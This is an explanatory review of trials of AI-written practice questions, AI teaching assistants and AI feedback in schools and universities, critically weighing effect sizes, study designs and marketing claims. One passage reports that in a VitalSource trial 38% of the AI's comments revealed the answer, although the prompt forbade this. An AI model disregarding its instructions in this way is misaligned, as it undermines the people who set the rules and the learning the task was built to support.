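A teacher who has checked ten AI-written fraction questions still doesn't know whether her class will learn more from them than from what she would otherwise have set. Suppose (these figures are invented) that children who get no practice average 60 on a test two weeks later, while those who practise with either the textbook or the AI-written questions average 66. The AI-written questions have raised scores by six points compared with no practice, but they haven't raised them compared with the textbook.

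Trials of AI-written questions can make either comparison, but only the comparison with the textbook tests whether AI adds anything. Other trials give an AI tool to one group of teachers and not to another. They measure the combined effect of everything the tool changes, which may include teachers' explanations and preparation as well as the practice they set.

### AI-written questions or no practice

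An, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, tested AI-written questions in two data science courses at Drexel University. For a week, lectures paused every 10 to 15 minutes while students answered five multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Google's Gemini models. Students saw at once whether they were right and could try as often as they liked. They averaged 89% on a quiz the following week. After a week of new material without practice questions, they averaged 73% on the next quiz.

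That gap is about 1.1 SD, more than five times what Kraft counts as a large effect in real schools, and practice probably doesn't account for all of it. The two quizzes covered different material, so the second may have been harder. There were also only 31 scores on the first quiz and 27 on the second. A better design would have had half the students practise in the first cycle and the other half in the second. Everyone in a course could then have taken the same two quizzes, and a hard quiz would have lowered both halves' scores.

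The students also saw only the better questions. The instructor typically had to request at least 15 questions to get five good ones, because about two thirds did not meet the course's objectives. One rejected question gave away its answer, Spark, by asking for the name of the engine described in the section "What is Spark?" Another listed "the mean of each column" and "the average of each column" as separate options. An and colleagues did not measure how long it took to select the questions.

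*A Pilot Test to Assess the Effectiveness of AI-Generated Practice Quizzes* compared two sections of an undergraduate business course, each with 32 students and taught by the same professor. The section that took AI-written quizzes before the first exam averaged 85.9% on it, while the section with no practice quizzes averaged 82.2% on the same exam. The difference is about 0.55 SD, and the sections had done about equally well on a pre-test. But with only one class on each side, other differences between the classes, such as an early start or a few talkative students, could have contributed to the gap.

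VitalSource, which sells digital textbooks with built-in AI-generated questions, has studied its own product. Its paper *Scaling the Doer Effect* summarises data from over 200 students in two semesters of a university cognitive psychology course. In autumn 2022, students could complete the assigned questions at any time before the end of the semester, and 40.3% of their attempts came too late to help them in the relevant exam. In spring 2023, students had to complete each chapter's questions before the exam that covered it. The share of late attempts fell to 6.8%, and average exam scores rose by nearly two percentage points.

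Both semesters used AI-generated questions, so the rise in scores doesn't show whether the questions helped, although VitalSource (2025) announced the study under a headline about their positive impact on students. Scores may have risen because of the earlier deadline or because the two groups of students differed.

The study also found that students who did more of the practice in spring got higher exam scores. This is the "doer effect" of the title, the idea that answering questions while reading teaches more than reading alone. *Scaling the Doer Effect* describes this analysis as correlational, and students who do more practice may also attend more lectures and start revising earlier. The questions may differ from what a chatbot writes today, since the first semester began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

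The strongest evidence in this group comes from four online experiments with adults, reported by Pan, Schweppe and colleagues in *Using ChatGPT-Generated Prequestions to Improve Memory and Text Comprehension*. They randomly assigned people to different ways of preparing to read a 675-word text about vehicle brakes. One way was to try answering questions such as "What distinguishes hydraulic brakes from mechanical brakes in automobiles?" Hardly anyone could answer these before reading, but trying to is meant to make people more curious or attentive, so that they learn more when they reach the answer in the text.

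In the first experiment, 45 people tried two questions from GPT-3.5 and then read the text, while another 45 only read it. About five minutes after reading, the first group scored 1.12 SD higher on the questions they had already seen and 0.78 SD higher on new questions written by people. They had also spent longer reading, 7.2 minutes compared with 5.6, which may explain part of the gain.

Two later experiments fixed the reading time and had the comparison group study an AI-written outline for as long as the other students spent on their questions. The questions still helped more. Their advantage was about 1 SD or more in one experiment. In the other it was smaller, as low as about a third of an SD, depending on the prompt and the type of test question.

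These studies make it likely that students can benefit from practising with AI-written questions, but they mostly confirm that practice works. Roediger and Karpicke's students benefited from testing themselves with only a blank sheet of paper, so a similar gain from AI-written questions doesn't mean that the AI added anything.

Comparing AI-written practice with no practice is still sensible for a teacher who would otherwise have set none. Pan and colleagues cite a survey in which 37% of university instructors offered practice questions before teaching a topic and 76% offered them afterwards. AI might add more by supplying questions for the start of a topic than by replacing the end-of-chapter exercises that most classes already have.

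### AI-written or human-written questions

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues compared AI-written with human-written questions. Before reading the text on brakes, 64 people got two questions from GPT-3.5, and another 64 got two that researchers had written for an earlier study. The human-written questions mostly required analysis, while GPT-3.5's were generally less demanding. Both groups did about equally well on the test. Their scores differed by at most 0.10 SD on any type of test question, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

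This is encouraging, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference that matters to a school. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, a simple experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d².

For a difference of 0.5 SD, this gives 64, the number Pan and colleagues used. But when both groups get practice, the difference is likely to be much smaller. Detecting 0.2 SD would take about 400 people per group, and detecting 0.1 SD about 1,600. A trial that assigns whole classes would need even more. This may be one reason such comparisons are rare.

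The timing of the test is a bigger problem, because a test given minutes after reading can favour the method that students remember less from later, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. There doesn't yet seem to be a study in which school pupils practised with either AI-written or human-written questions and then took the same test days or weeks later.

Other studies report how students scored on the questions themselves, which doesn't measure how much they learned from them. The children who tried the EDUMATH word problems solved about as many of the generated ones as the human-written ones, which shows that the two sets were about equally hard. An and colleagues cite a study in which university students scored almost 9% lower on questions written with an LLM, although they couldn't tell which ones those were. Lower scores during practice may mean that the questions were badly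 worded or that they were harder in a useful way, and a later test would be needed to tell which.

Pan and colleagues also compared a detailed prompt with a basic one. The detailed prompt limited the length of the questions and requested questions that drew on several parts of the text. The basic prompt was "Can you create a series of 2 questions from a passage?" On human-written test questions that no participant had seen before, people who had practised with the basic prompt's questions scored 0.45 SD higher than the detailed-prompt group in one experiment and about the same in the next. Detailed prompts may therefore matter less for learning than much advice to teachers implies, at least for a short factual text.

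The researchers had to rewrite one question because GPT-3.5, given the basic prompt, had referred to the passage as if readers had already seen it. A teacher who wants questions for the start of a topic should tell the LLM that her students haven't studied it yet.

### A trial of an AI tool for teachers

The trial that Barshay reported tested a much broader use of AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey an AI assistant for ten weeks in spring 2025. They analyzed data from 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

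The assistant used GPT-4o and a database of materials from the official curriculum. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the study by a former Spanish teacher who now writes about education policy, the assistant had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning, homework, exams and feedback, and teachers had an hour of training. The researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments instead of individual teachers, because colleagues in a department often share materials and a teacher without the assistant could have ended up using a colleague's AI-written worksheets.

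The study compared three groups of departments. One got only the assistant, another also got regular emails about how much they were using it, to test whether encouragement made a difference, and the third carried on as usual.

Students whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 SD less motivated. They rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger when the teacher had used AI more heavily before the trial.

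Average achievement did not change. Outside organisations set the exams, so generous marking by the teachers can't have hidden a fall. But among students of lower-performing teachers, exam scores fell by 0.13 SD and confidence fell by 0.18 SD. The fall in scores would be 2.6 points on the 100-point test in the opening section, which had an SD of 20. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, a critical essay about AI in teaching, reports that students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small gain.

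The headline that AI in teaching can undermine learning is therefore true for some of these students but not for the average one. Motivation fell more widely, and this is probably the firmer result because the harm to achievement appears only in a subgroup.

### Why motivation and some scores fell

About two thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests to produce something, such as lecture notes, homework, exams or a syllabus. Only 16% were about support for teaching itself, such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The typical conversation had two prompts. Sungu and colleagues take this as a sign that teachers mostly accepted the output, although the logs would not record any edits teachers made later in another program.

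Sungu suggested to Barshay that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their "personal voice". A history teacher who usually explains inflation with the price of simit, a sesame bread ring sold on Turkish streets, might instead hand out a correct but bland page about supply and demand. Losing that voice would explain why motivation fell overall even though average scores did not. It also fits the finding by Tan, Nam and colleagues that AI-written problems and comments are more alike than human ones. But the Turkish researchers did not examine the materials or observe lessons, so nobody knows whether the AI-generated materials were blander.

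Kirschner is more concerned with the thinking that teachers skip when AI writes their questions. A teacher who writes her own questions on fractions has to decide which mistakes to expect and what her class already knows, and she may then explain the topic better. If she lets AI write them, she may be less prepared, even if the questions are excellent. In that case, comparing AI-written and human-written worksheets would not reveal the harm.

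Sungu suspects that scores fell under lower-performing teachers because these teachers use the AI output as it is, while stronger teachers treat it as a first draft. This is plausible and consistent with the differences between teachers in how often they edit AI-written comments. But "lower-performing" here means that a teacher's students had previously done worse than those of colleagues in the same department. A good teacher who is usually given the weakest classes could fall into this group, so scores may have fallen partly because weaker students are more vulnerable to poor material, rather than because their teachers use AI badly.

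Kirschner also worries about fairness, because students with less support at home depend more on their teachers. He acknowledges that the study did not measure family income, and all the schools were private, so it can't show whether poorer students suffer more.

### How much weight the trial can bear

Students' exam scores were bunched near the top of the scale, so some harm or benefit in the stronger classes could have gone unnoticed. A strong student might learn less and still get full marks. This may exaggerate the contrast between stronger and weaker teachers. The researchers also measured motivation only at the end, so nobody can check whether the groups started out with similar motivation, though random assignment makes it likely.

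Teachers without the assistant could still use other AI tools, so the results may understate the risks of relying on AI, Sungu argues in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's article. That would be true if the assistant mainly increased the total amount of AI-written material. But if teachers who already used ChatGPT switched to the assistant, the trial partly compares one AI tool with another, and the problem could lie in this product. The larger fall among heavy users fits the second explanation, since heavy users in the comparison group presumably kept using AI. It could equally mean that heavy users relied on the new assistant the most.

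GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is far behind the models teachers can use now. If the harm came from materials that had mistakes or were too easy or too hard, newer models would probably cause less of it. If it came from teachers doing less of the thinking, a better model might not help, and might make the harm worse because teachers would see fewer reasons to check its output.

The trial's main limitation for practice questions is that it didn't measure their effect separately. Teachers also used the assistant for lecture notes, syllabuses and exams. The exercises could have raised students' scores while duller lectures lowered them, leaving the average unchanged. To isolate the effect of the questions, researchers could randomly assign classes to practise with either AI-written or textbook questions, while teachers keep their own lessons. All the classes would then take the same test some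 weeks later.

After using the assistant, teachers' views on whether AI helps or harms learning were unchanged on average, but those who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that the initial awe wears off as people notice the drawbacks.

### How others have read the results

*The Classroom AI Reality Check* argues that policy should be based on how ordinary teachers are likely to use AI, because experts who use it well are not typical. The argument has some force, since the Turkish teachers mostly asked for finished materials even though they had a purpose-built tool and some training. Their habits were not unusual, as the commentary also cites a survey by the research organisation Learning First of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, in which three quarters used AI to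 develop curriculum resources.

Kirschner goes further and calls the spread of AI in classrooms a morally unacceptable experiment on children. One trial that found no average change in achievement is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. He is more convincing when he argues that AI can usefully suggest possibilities for a teacher to judge, since the teacher still does the thinking, but the trial did not test this way of working either.

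Sungu rejects the idea that AI will ruin education. He concludes that access to AI alone does not improve teaching, and that teachers need training and better-designed tools. He uses AI to make interactive games and polls for his own university classes. In FutureEd's reprint, he says that the first output looks great, but that the examples and numbers often make no sense until he has worked on them, and that he ends up saving no time.

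### Trials elsewhere

Early results from Colombia look more favourable. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports on an ongoing study of ShaIA, an AI lesson-planning platform, in public secondary schools in low-income areas of Bogotá. A mathematics teacher describes her class and picks 10 to 15 factors that matter for it, such as recent migration or a disability. The platform then suggests ways to teach that class and uses them to build lesson plans, worksheets and assessments.

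In November 2025, a few months after the programme began, students in the schools with ShaIA scored about 0.2 SD higher in mathematics than students in the comparison schools, which is a large effect if it holds up. But the researchers were able to test students in only 29 of the 158 schools, and they did not choose those 29 at random. Some schools had also declined to take part, and a few comparison schools had received the platform. In the 20 tested schools that kept to their original random assignment, the estimated gain was 0.13 SD and could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives a higher estimate of about 0.4 SD, but it is based on only eight schools.

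Besides the software, the programme offered teachers an opening training session, three workshops, three webinars and four visits to their school. This support accounted for $6.94 of the total cost of $9.14 per student. The training may therefore have contributed more to the gain than the AI did. A comparison group with the same training but no platform would have helped to separate the two effects.

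Teachers in the Bogotá programme had more training than those in the Turkish one, which may explain why the Bogotá programme did better, but the trials also differed in the type of school, the subjects, the tool and the exams. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call their results preliminary, and they planned a final round of tests by the end of the 2026 school year.

Other trials of AI tools for teachers have produced little evidence about learning so far. Results on test scores from the Peruvian trial of Copilot are still to come. The Education Endowment Foundation's trial of Aila measured preparation time and the quality of resources, which was no worse with AI. It did not measure what pupils learned, and teachers used Aila for so few lessons that any effect on test scores would probably have been too small to detect.

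Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 SD in mathematics from a randomised trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. The students worked with Gemini during lessons, so the result doesn't show whether students learn more when a teacher uses AI to prepare their material.

A registered trial in the Dominican Republic may provide more relevant evidence. *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* describes a test of three AI platforms for mathematics from February to June 2026, with students' end-of-year scores as the main outcome. No results seem to be available yet. The platforms come with training and implementation support, so even a clear gain would not show how much of the improvement came from the AI.

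## Whether students learn more from AI feedback

A student can improve her essay by pasting in a sentence from an LLM without learning anything. For example, if she wrote that Macbeth feels no guilt, the LLM might suggest "Macbeth fears that not even Neptune's ocean could wash away his guilt." Pasting this in improves the essay, which is a revision gain, but she has made a learning gain only if she checks her own quotations when she writes about Lady Macbeth's sleepwalking the next month.

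A comment that improves a student's second draft more may teach her less. Suppose she is writing about Macbeth. Asking her "Why does he think the sea can't wash his hand clean?" might lead to a clumsier second draft than giving her a ready-made sentence, but it makes her reread the line. A trial that scores only second drafts could therefore favour the comment that teaches less.

The timing of a test matters too. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1995 review of feedback in computer-based teaching. The average effect was 0.80 SD in 22 studies that tested students immediately, but 0.35 SD in nine that tested them later.

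### The FeedbackWriter trial

Lu and colleagues measured both kinds of gain in their trial of FeedbackWriter, the system that drafts comments for teaching assistants to accept, edit or reject. The trial ran from January to April 2025 in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. One assignment asked students to analyse either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on farms' water use.

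For each rubric item, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences and judges whether the essay meets the item. It then drafts praise if the essay does or a guiding question if it doesn't. For a student who had considered only how the tax affects consumers, the draft began, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" The assistant sees the relevant sentences highlighted and can reverse GPT-4o's judgement. The comment box starts empty, so the student sees only what the assistant chooses to put there.

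The comparison group also got feedback, from assistants who had the same rubric, the same collection of past comments and a matching screen, but no AI suggestions. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants, along with their classes, to one version for the first assignment and switched them for the second. Each student therefore got AI-mediated comments on one essay and purely human comments on the other, so a strong class or a generous assistant affected the results for both versions.

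The average draft went from meeting 47% of the rubric to meeting 69% with AI-mediated feedback, and from 50% to 67% with human feedback. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues found that the AI-mediated revisions scored about five percentage points higher, which they report as an effect size of 0.50. Final scores had an SD of 17 points, so the effect would be nearer 0.3 by the simple definition in the opening section. Lu and colleagues probably divided by the smaller spread that remains after the adjustments.

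Either figure is impressive for a comparison with trained assistants, but one reason for caution is that students in the AI group got many more comments, an average of 10.5 versus 6.6 on the first assignment and 15.1 versus 7.5 on the second. They may have improved more because the comments covered more of the rubric, even if each comment was no better. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI as without it.

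The other concern is that GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same rubric and procedure. If it misapplied a rubric item, its suggestions could lead students to make the same mistake, and it would then give them higher scores for it. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with 85% of its judgements, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could have inflated the gain.

### What the quiz showed

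The day after the final draft was due, students could take a quiz on the same economics for extra credit. The average score was 59% after AI-mediated feedback and 56% after human feedback. That gap seems to come from differences in which quiz students took. The second quiz was about 35 points harder, and more of the students who took it were in the human-feedback group. After adjustment, scores were 0.7 points lower with AI-mediated feedback, but the margin of error was about 1.4 points, so there was no detectable difference.

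The adjustment compares students whose final drafts were equally good, so it leaves out any learning that came from AI-mediated feedback helping students write better drafts. Including that learning would change the adjusted figure little, because in these data a final draft that was five points better went with a quiz score only about half a point higher.

The result is therefore good evidence against a gain of several points on this quiz. But both groups received comments and may have learned equally from them, so it does not show that students learned nothing from AI-mediated feedback. About a fifth of the students skipped the quiz. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gave students too little practice, since an idea such as using a tax to correct a market failure might come up only once. The quiz also tested knowledge of economics, so a student who had become better at building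 an argument might not have scored higher. The first draft of her next essay would be a better test of that skill.

Other studies have found similar gaps between assisted and unassisted work. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 causal studies and concluded that students do better while they have AI, but that results are mixed once they work without it. Chen and colleagues' paper on feedback from o1 and teaching assistants describes a study in which Zhou and colleagues gave beginner programmers GPT-4 comments on their errors for the first half of each module and then withdrew them. Students with the comments did better and got stuck less often, but almost all the benefits disappeared in the second half.

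### Writing in English lessons

The best-known school trial, recounted by Chen and colleagues, dates from 2024 and is now old. Meyer and colleagues had 459 tenth-graders who were learning English as a foreign language write and revise an argumentative essay. Half got comments from GPT-3.5, and the others were only told to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 SD. On a second essay, on a new topic and without comments, the difference was 0.13 SD and could have been due to chance.

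A trial of that size could easily miss a small learning gain. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, detecting a true difference of 0.13 SD would take about 950 students per group, roughly four times as many as Meyer and colleagues had. They also compared AI feedback with no feedback, which favours AI because most English teachers write at least something on a draft.

Kinder and colleagues compared AI feedback with a stronger alternative, though not in a school. They asked 269 trainee teachers in Germany to judge a fictional teacher's recommendation. Some got GPT-4 comments on their own answers, while others all got the same expert explanation. On a new case, the GPT-4 group justified their decisions slightly better but were no more accurate. Few other studies have shown a learning gain over decent feedback.

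There is little newer evidence from schools. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update of the earlier review, counts 52 causal papers, up from 20 in March, but only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in US schools. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes a group of studies that includes an evaluation of Quill, a reading and writing tool. Accelerate, which funds research on tutoring and school technology, quotes a teacher in Newark who saw "tremendous growth" in how her students used evidence from texts, but in September it had not yet published the results.

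Older software gives some idea of the longer-term effects. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback* describes a system that gave school students immediate comments on their writing. The gains on a 900-point state test of reading and writing were about 9 points in the first year, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. The researchers suspected that students used the system less as they moved up to high school.

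### Pooled results on writing and feedback

In a meta-analysis, Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 studies, with 4,813 students, that compared AI feedback with human feedback. Students with AI feedback performed 0.25 SD better on average, but the plausible range ran from 0.11 SD worse to 0.60 SD better. They conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the range is too wide to show that the two are equally effective, since it includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit.

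The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, probably in part because the studies compared different things. The AI feedback came from older grammar checkers as well as chatbots, and the human feedback came from classmates as well as teachers. Matching a classmate's comments is much less impressive than matching an experienced teacher's.

*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) pooled 33 studies of automated feedback at secondary schools and universities. Writing improved by 0.36 SD overall. Gains in structure and content were still present in later tests, but gains in grammar and spelling had disappeared. Little of the improvement carried over to new writing tasks, and the effect of ChatGPT's feedback was not statistically significant. The studies were published by the end of 2024, so few could have used a model that teachers would choose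 now.

Simply counting favourable studies gives a more positive picture. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming sorts 75 studies of AI in education into 49 that were broadly positive, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 that were negative. His count covers much more than feedback, and it gives the same weight to a better second draft after AI comments as to a better exam result a month later.

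### Mathematics practice in Hamilton County

Mathematics software already tells students whether an answer is right and shows them a worked solution, so AI feedback has to improve on that. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, in a study of more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 (ages 11 to 14) in Hamilton County, Tennessee. During one lesson in March 2026, every student used a practice program called NUMI, which provided videos, questions and immediate marking.

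After a mistake, students in the comparison group saw the worked solution. Students in the AI group usually worked through the solution step by step with an AI tutor, which asked questions and was designed not to give direct answers. They could also sometimes get a hint before answering, so the trial tested slightly more than feedback.

The researchers also required a random half of the students in each group to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They expected AI to help these students more, because a student who can't skip ahead has a reason to understand her mistake.

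Under the stricter rule, AI made students 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. Because the lesson had a fixed length, they also got through fewer questions.

A week later, students took a four-question test without AI, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that other students had practised. Among students under the stricter rule, 40.2% of the AI group and 37.0% of the comparison group correctly answered the question that matched their first exercise. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 15. The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question from the topic they had not practised, so the AI group does not seem to have been better at mathematics to begin with.

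Three percentage points on a single question is about 0.06 SD, which is small, but a single lesson of practice had raised scores on that type of question by only about four points. Without the stricter rule, AI made almost no difference to the test results. The researchers focused on the first exercise because nearly everyone reached it, whereas AI affected who reached the second. That choice is reasonable, but the three-point difference still comes from the most favourable of several comparisons.

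Without AI, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points but did not improve their scores a week later, so students' success during practice can be a misleading way to judge software. AI can widen the gap between practice and later performance. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice but worse on an exam taken without it. A version that held back answers neither lowered nor raised exam scores.

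A smaller trial had a more favourable result. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes 165 students aged 13 to 15 who got help by chat from a human tutor, help from Google's LearnLM supervised by a tutor, or prewritten hints. On the next, harder topic, they succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after prewritten hints. A new topic is a better test of learning than a second try at the same question, but the trial was small and students reached the new topic soon after getting help.

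### Goblins and comparisons without random assignment

Much larger gains appear in the marketing of Goblins, an AI tutor that questions students as they write out and talk through mathematics problems. In *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?*, the company's chief executive, Sawyer Altman, cites a University of Maryland study of 6,000 users. He says that doing two problems a week, which takes about five minutes, produced about 0.24 SD of growth, and that students who did ten a week made almost two school years of progress in one year.

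Five minutes a week comes to about three hours over a school year. *One Click Away* (2026) reports that in a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students who used Khan Academy and its AI tutor in daily remedial sessions gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Goblins may be better, but it would have to produce several times the gain in far less time.

The Maryland study did not assign students at random. According to Goblins, it compared users in Arizona's Deer Valley school district with similar classmates. Users may still have been more conscientious than classmates with the same starting score, or had more help at home, and might have improved more even without Goblins. This problem is worst for the students who did ten problems a week, because they are likely to differ most from their classmates. The study could also understate Goblins' effect if teachers set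 extra practice for students who were falling behind.

Goblins also advertises a gain of 0.20 SD in eight weeks at another group of schools, "about 10 times the typical math tool". That study was not randomised either. The benchmark is Kraft's median for education programmes in general, rather than for mathematics tools. That median is 0.10 SD over a school year, which was scaled down to eight weeks and rounded to 0.02 on the assumption that gains build up evenly through the year. The comparison also sets one product's result against the median of a very mixed group of programmes.

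### AI-written or fixed feedback

A large trial by VitalSource found little difference between fixed feedback and AI-written feedback that responds to a student's own mistake. *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, by Johnson, Dittel and colleagues, reports the trial, which used fill-in-the-blank questions in 1,363 digital textbooks, mostly for university courses, in April and May 2026. Each time a student got a question wrong, the software randomly chose which kind of feedback to show. The data cover 5,596 students and 33,834 wrong first answers.

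In one question, from a law textbook, students had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about a worker's "personal injury by ______". The answer was "accident". When a student answered "negligence", the AI explained why that was wrong and then asked, "What do we call an unexpected event that results in harm?" The fixed feedback was another sentence from the book with the same word missing, about a worker who saw a psychiatrist for a year after the ______.

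| What the student did next | AI-written feedback | Fixed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Answered wrongly again | 18.5% | 14.6% |
| Asked to see the answer | 61.0% | 64.3% |

AI-written feedback led slightly more students to try again, but the extra attempts were wrong. The software replaced 38% of the AI's comments with preset feedback because those comments contained the answer, which the prompt had forbidden. Estimates that account for these replacements lead to the same conclusion.

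All the researchers work for VitalSource, which sells the textbooks and built both kinds of feedback. The result doesn't help to promote the company's newer AI feedback, though it does make the older fixed feedback look good. The paper's subtitle says that fixed feedback outperformed the AI, which is a stronger claim than the randomised result supports. Students succeeded more often after seeing a second sentence from the book (18.4%) than after an AI comment (14.5%), but the software could find such a sentence for only some questions, and those may have been easier.

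The trial used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model chosen partly for speed and cost, and students had to recall a single word. A stronger model might do better, and AI comments have a clearer advantage when a student has to explain something. The trial also measured only students' next attempt at the same question, so it can't show which feedback helped them remember the word a week later.

### Whether students trust and use AI feedback

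Kaliisa and colleagues found that students rated AI feedback 0.20 SD lower than human feedback on average, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 SD lower to 0.27 SD higher. They also describe a 2023 study in which some learners of English liked the speed and precision of AI comments, while others preferred talking to a tutor. The two kinds of feedback led to similar results.

Students could rate AI feedback low because of the comments themselves or because they know AI wrote them. Some evidence points to the second explanation. In the research mentioned earlier, students thought less of the same feedback once they knew it came from AI. Chen and colleagues report that when Rüdian and colleagues gave 32 trainee teachers comments from either their teacher or an LLM without saying which, the two groups found them about equally helpful. Of the 22 trainees who guessed the source, 13 were right,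 which is little better than chance.

The comments themselves can also put students off. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know the source of comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of those from AI, but fewer than 20% of those from their instructors. The students may have been right to reject the AI comments, since rejecting a mistaken comment is a good use of feedback.

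Students received FeedbackWriter's comments under the teaching assistants' names, so the study did not test whether they would trust AI feedback. They knew that a study was under way, but a person vouched for each comment. The revision gain might be smaller if the same comments were labelled as AI.

Students' ratings of feedback are also a poor guide to how much they will improve. In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, students rated the GPT-3.5 comments 1.19 SD more useful than a bare instruction to revise, but the comments improved their revisions by only 0.19 SD. A teacher can learn more by asking students to write next to one comment what they changed and why. A student who just pasted in the sentence about Neptune's ocean will struggle to explain the change.
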